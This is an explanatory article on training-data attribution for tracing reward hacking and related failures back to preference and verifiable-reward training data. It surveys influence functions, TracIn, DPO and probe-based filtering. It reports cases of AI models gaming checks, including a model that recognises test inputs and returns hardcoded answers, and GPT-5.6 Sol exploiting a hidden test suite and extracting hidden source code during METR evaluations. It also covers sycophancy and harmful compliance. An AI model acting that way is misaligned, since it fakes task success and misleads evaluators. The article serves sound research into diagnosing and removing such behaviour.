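# Training-data attribution for reward hacking and reasoning failures in preference and verifiable-reward training

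## What is training-data attribution, and how do preference and reward training work?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of the trained model. Here the behaviour is cheating, in which a language model earns a high reward without doing the work that the reward should measure. The model's developer wants to know which examples led to the cheating so that it can remove or correct them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, though METR regards neither figure as a robust measurement.

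Researchers designed most attribution methods for supervised learning, where a model trains on a fixed set of examples. Preference and reward training differ from this, sometimes slightly and sometimes greatly, because the model may generate its own training data during training.

### A question about a different training run

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its training data were different. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) consider how a prediction would change if a training point were removed or its values slightly altered. Measuring such a change requires expressing the behaviour as a number, called the attribution target. This is usually the loss on a test response, which falls as the probability the model assigns to the response rises.

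Many papers call a training example "helpful" if it lowers the test loss. The word has its ordinary meaning when the test response is an honest solution, but when the response is an instance of cheating, the "helpful" examples are the ones that made the cheating more likely, and these are the examples the developer is looking for.

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, retrain from the start and see how far the target has moved. This change, called the leave-one-out effect, takes a lot of computation to measure, partly because one example in a large dataset does little and the randomness of training can easily hide its effect. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes a compressed form of influence score, includes a check that measured the effects of 50 examples by training GPT-2 small, a model of only 124 million parameters, 2,550 times. For each of 50 random seeds, one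 model was trained on 1,024 text sequences and 50 more were trained on the same set, each with a different sequence removed. The corpus behind the experiment has 232,585 sequences.

The leave-one-out effect can understate the importance of near-identical examples. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that deleting one of them may change nothing, even though the copies together matter a lot. In a dataset with a thousand near-copies of the same exploit, every copy could have an effect close to zero.

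### Estimating the effect from gradients

Most practical methods use gradients instead of retraining the model. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the gradients of a training example and a test response point the same way, an update that reduces the loss on one tends to reduce it on the other.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang took over from robust statistics, start from a trained model and work out how its parameters would shift if one example had slightly more weight in the training loss. For a training example z and a test example z′ the influence on the test loss is

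I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the trained parameters and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. In words: take the two gradients, rescale one of them by the inverse of the Hessian, multiply them together and flip the sign. The rescaling allows for the rest of the dataset. In some directions the other examples hold the parameters firmly in place and in others only loosely, and a push in a loose direction moves the model further. Since removing an example from a dataset of n examples amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n, the estimated leave-one-out change in the test loss is −I(z, z′)/n.

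A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, about 15 quadrillion for GPT-2 small, so nobody computes it in full. Koh and Liang's procedure needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, and later methods such as EK-FAC approximate the matrix layer by layer. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Large neural networks do not meet this assumption, but logistic regression on images of handwritten digits does, and there Koh and Liang found that predicted changes closely matched actual ones.

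TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, dispenses with the minimum and follows training as it happened. Suppose a training step uses the single example z with learning rate η. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by −η times the gradient on z. For a small move, the loss on z′ then falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding this up over every training step that used z gives the influence of z on z′. Few developers can replay every step, so the practical version uses K saved checkpoints instead:

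TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₖ, z′), for k = 1 to K

Here wₖ is the set of parameters at checkpoint k, ηₖ the learning rate around that time and ℓ the loss.

Take a model with two parameters, two checkpoints and a learning rate of 0.1. At checkpoint one the training gradient is (1, 2) and the test gradient is (3, −1). Their dot product is 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1, which contributes 0.1. At checkpoint two the gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 1), with a dot product of 2, which contributes 0.2. The TracIn score is 0.3. It is positive, so training on this example lowers the test loss, by roughly 0.3 in total if the approximations hold. A negative score would mean that training on the example raises the test loss. (Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign, since it gives the change in loss and TracIn gives the reduction.)

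On a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate for each training step and the actual change in test loss. Using only a handful of checkpoints introduces more error than the first-order approximation does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, names this as a possible source of inaccuracy, and Pruthi and colleagues found that scores improve with more checkpoints, especially ones from periods when the loss was falling quickly.

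The derivation above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all current language models with AdamW, which carries momentum from earlier steps and scales each parameter's update separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the resulting error for a close relative of TracIn. Their ground truth was a narrow form of leave-one-out, which drops an example from one training step only and then continues training as before. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, scores that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.37 with this ground truth, and scores that followed AdamW had 0.73. The error also grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining training steps.

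The method introduced in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a linear approximation, compresses the gradients by random projection and then applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that the linear approximation distorts the scores considerably but still separates very influential examples from uninfluential ones. It also finds that using too few projections can spoil this separation.

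### Checking scores against retrained models

An influence score is a prediction, so it needs a test. Looking at the top-ranked examples and finding them plausible is a poor one: Park and colleagues note that two images can look alike without the one having much effect on how the model treats the other. They proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the standard metric. To compute it, a researcher

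1. draws many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of it;
2. trains a model on each subset and records the target, such as the loss on a test response;
3. predicts the target for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it;
4. computes the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded values.

A score of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means its predictions were unrelated to the results.

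Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe their open-source attribution library in *Bergson*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared four methods over 400 retrained models and 50 test items.

| Method | How it estimates the effect of an example | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates exactly through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each | 0.387 |
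| EK-FAC | Influence function at one checkpoint, with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function at one checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC, in the top row, scores far higher than the rest, but it requires control of the training run. A researcher with only the final weights is limited to methods like those in the bottom two rows. A ranking with a low LDS can still be useful. *LoRIF* reports a test on the full corpus, using a configuration with an LDS of 0.34. Removing the 128 top-ranked sequences and retraining raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) by about 0.87 on average over ten test passages, while removing the 128 lowest-ranked sequences lowered it by 0.07.

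The metric is noisy because two models trained on the same subset with different seeds produce different outputs, which moves the measured correlation towards zero however good the scores are. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) quantify this effect for ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, averaging R seeds per subset gives the true correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R). With the customary five seeds, a flawless method would score about 0.77 on an image classifier, for which they estimated a typical λ of 3.43, and about 0.96 on GPT-2, for which λ was 0.39. By estimating the noise and correcting for it, they reproduced five-seed scores with two to five times fewer training runs.

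*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the LDS cannot grade attribution for one specific checkpoint, because it measures what models trained on such data do on average. This limitation matters more for the developer whose model cheats. If the model learned an exploit partly by chance in one training run, a method with an excellent LDS could still miss the cause in that run.

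### How the training methods work

Everything above assumes that the list of training examples exists before training starts and that removing one example doesn't change the others. The methods that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant or a reasoning model meet this assumption to different degrees.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict each response token by token. The dataset is fixed, so the attribution methods apply without changes. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset of proxies for hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

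**Reward models.** For many tasks nobody can write down the ideal response, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers train it on preference pairs to give the preferred response the higher number. Because the pairs form a fixed dataset, attribution for the reward model alone is ordinary supervised attribution.

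**Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The language model generates responses, called rollouts, which a reward model or another scorer grades. A second network estimates the expected reward, and the advantage of a rollout or action is its reward minus this baseline. The update makes sampled tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, while a clipping rule limits the benefit of moving the model far in one update. The updated model then generates the next batch.

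**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or generating responses during training. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. In standard DPO the dataset is fixed, but each example contains two responses that push the model's updates in opposite directions.

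**Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** resembles PPO but drops the network that estimates the expected reward. The model produces several rollouts for the same prompt, and each rollout's advantage depends on how its reward compares with those of the others. The same rollout can therefore give a different training signal in a different group.

**RLVR.** In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program sets the reward. An answer checker compares the final number in a mathematics solution with the known answer, or a test suite runs the code that the model wrote. Either PPO or GRPO can then update the model. Developers need neither human preferences nor a reward model. They fix the prompts and the checker in advance, and the model writes the responses.

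In PPO, GRPO and RLVR, "remove one example and train again" is ambiguous because removing a rollout from early in training changes the model slightly, and it then generates different rollouts for the rest of the run.

### Three meanings of "step"

The word "step" is often confusing in this field because it has several meanings. A training step is one update of the parameters, and TracIn's checkpoints are snapshots taken between training steps. A loop step is one pass through the repeated part of a looped transformer, a network that applies the same block of weights several times before producing an output. A reasoning step is one stage in a written chain of reasoning, such as a line of algebra.

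In a looped model, a "step" can be a training step, a reasoning step or a loop step. For example, a model that has had 10,000 training steps might solve an equation in five lines. Each line is a reasoning step made up of many tokens. For each token, the model may run its block eight times, and each run is a loop step. No training steps take place while it solves the equation. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) divides a TracIn score among loop steps with a method called Step-Decomposed Influence (SDI). In that paper, a result about "step 3" concerns the third pass through the block, not the third line of a proof.

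### Reward hacking, and the difference between catching it and tracing it

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. It is possible only when the reward measures the task imperfectly, whether the reward is learned or computed by a program.

As an example of a flawed learned reward, suppose people comparing responses tended to prefer the more thorough answer, and thorough answers were usually longer. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to use length as a proxy for thoroughness. A language model trained with this reward model can then raise its reward by padding its answers.

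A verifier can be flawed even if it reports test results accurately. Suppose a model is rewarded whenever its program passes ten tests, and the model can read the test file. It can write a program that recognises the ten inputs and returns the expected outputs. That program passes every test but doesn't work on other inputs.

METR saw behaviour of the second type in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment as cheating, along with using strategies that the task disallows. These attempts occurred during evaluations, so they show what the model was disposed to do by then, but not which rewards, if any, had encouraged it.

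Detecting a hack means deciding whether the model cheated in a given rollout. A person can do this by reading the rollout, or a monitor can do it automatically, and neither needs access to the training data. Detection let METR discard cheating attempts and recompute its estimate, which gave 71 hours with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Attribution starts from an already detected hack and looks for the training items that made it more likely. It requires the training data, usually gradients as well, and some way of turning "this kind of cheating" into a target.

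Quirke and colleagues describe one such way, which is to sample several responses to a prompt that brings out the behaviour, have a language model grade how strongly each response shows it, and use the grades as rewards in a GRPO loss. The gradient of that loss then replaces the test gradient. GRPO is used here to define the target, and the model itself may have been trained with any method. They report that Jaburi and colleagues used this method in 2025 to trace emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data produces much broader misbehaviour. Filtering out the data the method identified reduced the misbehaviour about as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful content, and in some cases more.

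Searching the training data for hacks cannot replace attribution, because hacks only sometimes teach a model to hack, and examples that don't look like hacks can also cause hacking. A rollout that cheats but earns only its baseline reward has an advantage of zero, so its reward does not push the model towards cheating again. In the length example, every preference pair could be an honest judgement by a careful rater. A detector run over the pairs would then flag none of them, even though together they taught the reward model to give higher scores to padded answers.

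## How is influence computed for a preference pair?

A preference pair is fixed data, so Koh and Liang's influence formula applies to it once the loss is known. Unusually, this loss depends only on how the model scores one response relative to the other. An influence score for a pair therefore estimates the effect of training on that comparison, rather than on a single text.

### The reward model

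Let r(x, y) be the reward for a response y to a prompt x. Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If y⁺ has a reward of 2 and y⁻ has a reward of 1, the probability that y⁺ is preferred is σ(1), or about 0.73. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged. Preference data can therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

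The loss on a pair d is the negative logarithm of this probability. Writing Δ for the reward gap, the loss and its gradient are

ℓ(d) = −log σ(Δ)

∇ℓ(d) = −σ(−Δ) · (∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻))

The bracket in the gradient is the contrast, the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's. The factor σ(−Δ) is a weight equal to the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected response being preferred. This weight is near 0 for pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin and near 1 for pairs it ranks incorrectly by a wide margin.

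To score a pair, a researcher needs a target, and the usual one is the total loss L(V) on a set V of validation pairs. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, put the preference loss into Koh and Liang's formula:

I(d, V) = −∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

where H is the Hessian of the average preference loss over the training set. Substituting the gradient above, with w for a pair's weight and c for its contrast, gives

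I(d, V) = −w(d) · Σⱼ w(j) · c(j)ᵀ H⁻¹ c(d), for every pair j in V

If the training pair's contrast points the same way as the validation pairs' contrasts (after the rescaling by H⁻¹), the score is negative and more weight on the pair would lower the validation loss on V. If it points the other way, the score is positive and more weight would raise that loss.

### One response, two different lessons

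Suppose a reward model is a weighted sum of two features, accuracy (0 or 1) and length in hundreds of words. Response A is accurate and 200 words long, so its features are (1, 2). In one pair, a rater prefers A to an inaccurate response of the same length, with features (0, 2). The contrast between their features is (1, 0), so training on this pair increases the weight on accuracy. In another pair, a rater prefers A to an accurate response of 100 words, with features (1, 1). The contrast is (0, 1), so training on this pair increases the weight on length.

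Suppose an accurate 100-word response beats an accurate 200-word one in a validation pair, giving a contrast of (0, −1). If both parameters of the reward model start at zero, every weight is 0.5. A single training step on the accuracy pair with a learning rate of 0.1 doesn't change the validation loss, while the same step on the length pair raises it by about 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025. Response A is the chosen response and a good answer in both training pairs, but only the length pair makes the validation loss worse.

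The smallest unit a developer can remove or relabel is the preference pair, because deleting one response would leave no comparison to train on. A pair's influence score can be split into a term for the chosen response and a term for the rejected one, but both terms share a weight that depends on the two responses together. It is therefore better to ask which pairs taught the model to reward padding than which responses did.

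### Direct preference optimisation

DPO applies the same loss to the language model itself. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, begins with the usual objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model π₀. The number β sets how strongly the objective discourages moving away. The best possible policy for a given reward has a closed form:

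π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it's the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains of the reward is β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), which *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) calls the DPO implicit reward. Define the margin of a pair as

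m = log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))

Then the DPO loss is −log σ(βm), and its gradient is

∇ℓ(d) = −β · σ(−βm) · (g⁺ − g⁻)

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses. The frozen reference model affects the result only through the margin. (Some papers include β in the margin, which changes the numbers but not the loss.)

The margin measures movement since the start of training. If the chosen response's log-likelihood has risen by 12 and the rejected response's has fallen by 8, the margin is 20. It is also 20 if the two have fallen by 5 and 25, so a large margin doesn't guarantee that the chosen response has become more likely. At β = 0.1 the weight β · σ(−βm) behaves like this:

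| Margin | Weight on the contrast |
|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.012 |
| 40 | 0.002 |

Training starts from the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.05. Once a pair reaches a margin of 20, its weight is about a quarter of that. If the contrast hasn't changed much, another small update on the pair would have about a quarter of its original effect. The pair has little further first-order influence because the model has already learned it.

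A pair that taught an exploit early and thoroughly may look unimportant if a researcher compares gradients only at the end of training. The inverse Hessian can partly correct for this, since the loss surface also flattens as the model fits the pairs, but a plain dot product of gradients does not. TracIn would do better if the developer saved early checkpoints.

With plain dot products, the influence of one DPO pair on another is the product of their weights and the dot product of their contrasts. Expanding that dot product gives four terms. The chosen-with-chosen and rejected-with-rejected terms are added, and the two chosen-with-rejected terms are subtracted. In a looped transformer, a researcher could in principle also split each term by loop step.

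### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested whether the reward-model scores can identify pairs with a known bias. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences, and corrupted some of the labels. For length bias, they selected 20% of the pairs and made the longer response the winner in each, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, two language models rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers swapped the labels when the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points, which flipped 4.17%. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on each corrupted set.

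Each bias had its own validation set, and the method depends mostly on these sets. The Concise set has 2,629 pairs in which human raters chose the shorter response, and the Less Sycophantic set has 171 pairs in which they chose the less sycophantic one. A training pair that leads the model to prefer longer responses should raise the loss on the Concise set and therefore have a high influence score.

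Computing the scores for an 8-billion-parameter model relies on two shortcuts. The first, an existing approximation called DataInf, inverts each training pair's matrix separately and averages the results, instead of inverting the average of the matrices. This reduces the whole calculation to dot products between gradients. The second shortcut compresses each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 by shuffling the entries, flipping signs at random and summing the results in bins. For 100,000 pairs, this cuts storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. Compression takes 11.1 hours, and computing the scores then takes 92 seconds. DataInf without compression takes 28.8 hours.

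The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The alternatives were the reward model's confidence in the label, the entropy of its prediction, and two measures of how far a pair's internal activations lie from those of the validation set. The best of these, confidence, reached 0.616 for length and 0.585 for sycophancy. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro which response was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores caught more flipped pairs than GPT-4o, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy, and more than Gemini-1.5-Pro, by 25.6 and 11.9. Both models date from 2024, so a current model might well close the gap.

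A detector with an AUC of 0.8 still raises many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 80% of the flipped length pairs, it also flags about a third of the unflipped ones. In a set of 15,000 pairs, it flags about 5,500, of which roughly 790 are flipped. Some of the false alarms may be real problems, though, because the original human labels are also biased. The researchers trained on the original labels and took the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores on the Concise set. Annotators who could not see the labels disagreed with 47 of them, compared with 13 in a random 100. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. Two of the four annotators co-wrote the paper.

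The scores depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with its opposite, in which raters had chosen the longer response, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.202. This is close to 1 minus the original 0.800, as one would expect if the validation contrasts had changed sign. A concise set from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, gave 0.620. The set can be small, since performance levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. A developer could probably write that many pairs by hand, but only for an exploit they already suspect.

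### Do the scores survive retraining?

A method can detect deliberately flipped labels without accurately predicting what the model would have learned without them. Min and colleagues did retrain a reward model, after flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs in the length experiment (9.84% of the dataset). Accuracy on the Concise set rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% of a model trained on the uncorrupted labels. But accuracy on the opposite set fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. The procedure had overcorrected the bias towards length and begun to introduce one towards brevity.

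This test has two further problems. The researchers used the same validation pairs to choose the flips and to grade the result, so some improvement was likely. Also, none of the reward models predicted human choices better than chance overall. Combining the two sets, which make up the full validation split of 6,121 pairs, gives an accuracy of about 47% for the corrupted data, 49% for the clean data and 49% after the flips. The test shows that the scores can steer a reward model in an intended direction, but it's weak evidence that they can repair one.

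Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, kept a separate test set. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, scored the pairs against 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful and retrained from the original checkpoint. The best result was a gain of 1.5% after removing 10% of the pairs. The gain was not statistically significant, and the sampling error with 1,000 test pairs is about as large. To save computation, they also discarded the posts being summarised, so the model judged the summaries without seeing the original posts.

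When they removed the 30% of pairs that plain gradient similarity (influence without the Hessian) ranked as most helpful, the reward model's accuracy fell to chance. Removing the top 30% by influence functions lowered it only to about 56%. For harmful pairs, gradient similarity did no better than random removal. If the target is an instance of cheating, a developer wants to find the pairs that "help" it, so gradient similarity, which also takes less compute, might be the better method for this purpose. This extrapolates from a single small dataset, and from general accuracy to a specific behaviour.

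Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest retraining experiments for DPO in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained two small models on 5,000 pairs, scored every pair by gradient similarity to 3,000 validation pairs, split the data into thirds by score and continued training on each third separately. Training on the low-scoring third raised the loss on held-out pairs, as expected. The middle third did best, lowering held-out loss steadily, while with the high-scoring third the loss fell and then rose again.

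A higher score did not mean a better pair. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the validation set only approximates human preferences and the top-scoring pairs match its quirks. Another possible reason is that a first-order score predicts the effect of a small step, while continued training on a third of the data takes many steps.

They also found that pairs with larger margins tended to have higher influence, with a correlation of 0.67 on one of the models, even though a large margin means a small weight in the table above. This is probably because the weight affects only the size of a score, while its sign depends on the direction of the contrast. Pairs with negative margins, which the model gets wrong, often conflict with the validation set and so receive large negative scores.

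Exact scores took about ten hours to compute for 5,000 pairs on a 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues built a substitute that takes five minutes. It uses the margin and the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a model trained on the validation set. Pairs in the middle range of both measures are kept. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B on the selected 64% of the data and, separately, on the rest, then used a language model to compare the results with the model from before DPO. On prompts from the same dataset, the win rate was 84.0% after training on the selected pairs, 77.6% on the full data, 74.8% on a random 64% and 64.3% on the dropped pairs.

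These gains are solid, but they validate the substitute rather than exact influence. The researchers retrained on data selected by exact influence only for Pythia-410M, where it gave 85.4%, compared with 86.1% for the substitute and 75.3% for the full data. All of these tests also change thousands of pairs at once, so a method could pass them and still be wrong about which fifty pairs led a model to pad its answers. That question is harder, and testing it requires removing the data behind one specific behaviour.

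The selected pairs also differed between models, overlapping more within a model family than across families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model. This fits the formulas, since both the weight and the contrast are computed from the current parameters. A developer therefore can't simply reuse a list of harmful pairs compiled for a different model.

### From the pair to the policy

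*More RLHF, More Trust?* by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) presented the first of these adaptations to cover the whole RLHF pipeline. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH and found that some behaviours got worse. Averaged over models and algorithms, agreement with stereotyped statements rose by 150% and accuracy on a truthfulness benchmark fell by 25%. To find out which data were responsible, they used DataInf with a different loss for each stage: the language-modelling loss for supervised fine-tuning, the Bradley–Terry loss for the reward model and the DPO loss for DPO. Each evaluation item paired the model's outputs from before and after a stage, so the target was the change in behaviour.

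Li and colleagues didn't retrain without the pairs they identified. Their main evidence for individual scores is that the scores mostly matched human intuition. They also justify the method by saying that the losses are convex. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the reward gap, but not in a neural network's parameters.

For PPO, Li and colleagues computed influence only on the reward model. The language model in PPO does not minimise a loss over a fixed set of examples, so a preference pair contributes no training gradient to the language model. They argued that the reward model was a reasonable substitute because maximising its reward had caused the change in behaviour.

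This leaves a gap exactly where reward hacking happens. Liu and colleagues describe the reward model as a surrogate objective, and warn that a policy may exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. A preference pair reaches the policy through a chain:

1. The pair shifts the reward model's parameters.
2. The altered reward model gives different rewards to the policy's rollouts.
3. Those rewards change the advantages, and so the updates to the policy.
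4. The updated policy generates different rollouts, which the reward model scores in turn.

Influence functions cover the first link, and they cover the second for any given response. If the policy has begun to pad its answers, for example, the developer can use the reward gap between a padded and an unpadded answer to the same prompt as the attribution target. This gap is a better target than the loss on ordinary validation pairs, which usually predate the change in the policy and may contain nothing like the padded answers.

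The closed form from the DPO derivation gives a rough estimate of how a change in the reward model affects the policy. At the ideal optimum, the log-odds of the padded answer against the honest one equal their log-odds under the reference model plus the reward gap divided by β. If removing a group of pairs would narrow the gap by 0.2, and β is 0.1, the log-odds fall by 2 and the odds of padding fall by a factor of about 7. This result is derived, not measured, and real PPO runs stop well short of the optimum. A policy that never samples a padded answer is never rewarded for one, however wrong the reward model is. Two runs with the same reward model could therefore end with different exploits, and no score computed on the reward model alone can explain the difference.

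The cause may also be missing data rather than any existing pair. If every response in the dataset has between 100 and 400 words, the model has to extrapolate to score a 3,000-word answer. An influence method will still rank the existing pairs, but adding pairs with very long answers might be the better remedy.

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This makes it easier to trace an unwanted behaviour to its data, but reward exploitation is still possible. The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), left open how reward over-optimisation would appear in DPO, and whether a slight drop in performance in one of its own experiments was an example.

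## Can the preference data behind an unwanted behaviour be found and removed?

To test whether a suspected set of preference pairs causes a behaviour, researchers can remove the pairs and retrain the model. This requires the preference data, the training code and a copy of the model from just before DPO, and few developers release all three. The Allen Institute for AI releases them for its OLMo models, so two research groups were able to run the test on behaviours that nobody had planted. Removing 8% of the pairs got rid of most of the behaviour in one case, but removing 23% had almost no effect in the other.

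### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B. Before DPO, the model refuses nearly every harmful request in their test, even if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction such as a word limit. After DPO, it still refuses most of the bare requests but sometimes complies when a formatting instruction follows, so safety tests that use only bare requests would miss this behaviour. They sampled 100 responses to each of 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, and a language model judged 7.63% of the responses harmful.

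The DPO dataset has 378,341 pairs. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response.

To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri used a probe instead of gradients. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations, and a probe is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to some behaviour. They built theirs in three steps:

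1. They collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO model gave a harmful response, and only when the prompt included a formatting instruction.
2. They fed both models' responses to each prompt through the pre-DPO model and averaged the activations at layer 20 over each response.
3. They subtracted the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful response, and took the mean of these differences over the 150 prompts.

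Writing a(x, y) for the average activation on response y to prompt x, and v for the probe, the score of a training pair d is

score(d) = cos(v, a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The difference has the same form as the contrast in the DPO gradient, with activations in place of gradients. There is no counterpart to the weight, but this matters little here, because every pair has the same weight at the start of DPO.

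As a check, they added the probe to the pre-DPO model's activations while it answered. The model's harmful response rate rose from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on prompts without one.

They then removed the highest-scoring pairs or swapped their labels, and reran DPO. They compared the probe with LESS, a gradient-similarity method that accounts for the Adam optimiser, and with a language model that rated how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The table gives the harmful response rate after retraining; with the full dataset, the rate was 7.63%.

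| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Language-model judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |

The best filter cut the behaviour by 63% and the best relabelling by 78%. This is direct evidence that the preference data caused the behaviour, which the studies of biased reward models mostly lacked. Most of the highest-scoring pairs involved harmful requests where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had apparently rewarded some responses for following instructions that the model should have refused.

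Gradients did better than the probe when only 3,000 pairs were removed, and removing 12,000 pairs by gradients worked about as well as removing 30,000 by the probe. Swapping the labels of 12,000 pairs chosen by gradients lowered the rate to 2.57%, compared with 6.33% for pairs chosen by the probe. The results therefore don't show that probes are better in general. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy further down the ranking. Their confidence intervals cover only the choice of test prompts, not the randomness of training. Removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, so a gap of one percentage point between two methods may be due to chance.

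Filtering had almost no effect on mathematics or instruction following, though the model refused slightly more safe requests. Swapping 30,000 labels lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 72.5% to about 68%. Part of the benefit of swapping did not depend on which pairs were chosen, since swapping 30,000 random labels reduced the harmful rate to 4.96%.

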